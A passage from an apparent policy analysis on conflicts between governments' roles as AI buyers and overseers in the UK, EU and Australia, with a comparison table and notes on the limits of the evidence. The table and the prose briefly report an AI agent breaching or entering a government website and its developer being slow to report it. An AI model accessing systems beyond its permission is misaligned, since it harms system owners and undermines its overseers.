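| Where the roles met | AISI lost access to new models from companies the government works with | France defended Mistral during talks on the AI Act | OpenAI, a supplier, was slow to report its agent's breach |
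| Result | Access restored after 17 days | Binding duties stayed in the Act | Government promised legislation |

As in the US, governments in all three places want the economic benefits of AI from companies they also need to examine, and they often pursue both aims through the same officials or agreements. But none of the three has publicly punished a developer for its usage policy, as the Pentagon did. The UK and Australia may lack the means to do so. If the UK stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would lose a small customer, but AISI might lose access to Anthropic's models.

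These cases can't show how much procurement affects oversight, because the three governments differ in too many other ways. The EU agreed its AI Act before most of the deals in the table, so those deals can't explain why the law is strict. Australia promised legislation after an AI agent entered a government website. Britain relies on American cooperation for its testing, which would discourage it from confronting developers even if it bought nothing from them. France has a national AI company to protect, which has no Australian equivalent.

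There is also no reliable measure of how much each government depends on these developers. A memorandum may lead to no purchases, while an office software subscription can give thousands of civil servants access to a model without anyone announcing a deal. Without such a measure, researchers can't rank the three governments by dependence, let alone check whether oversight is weaker where dependence is greater.
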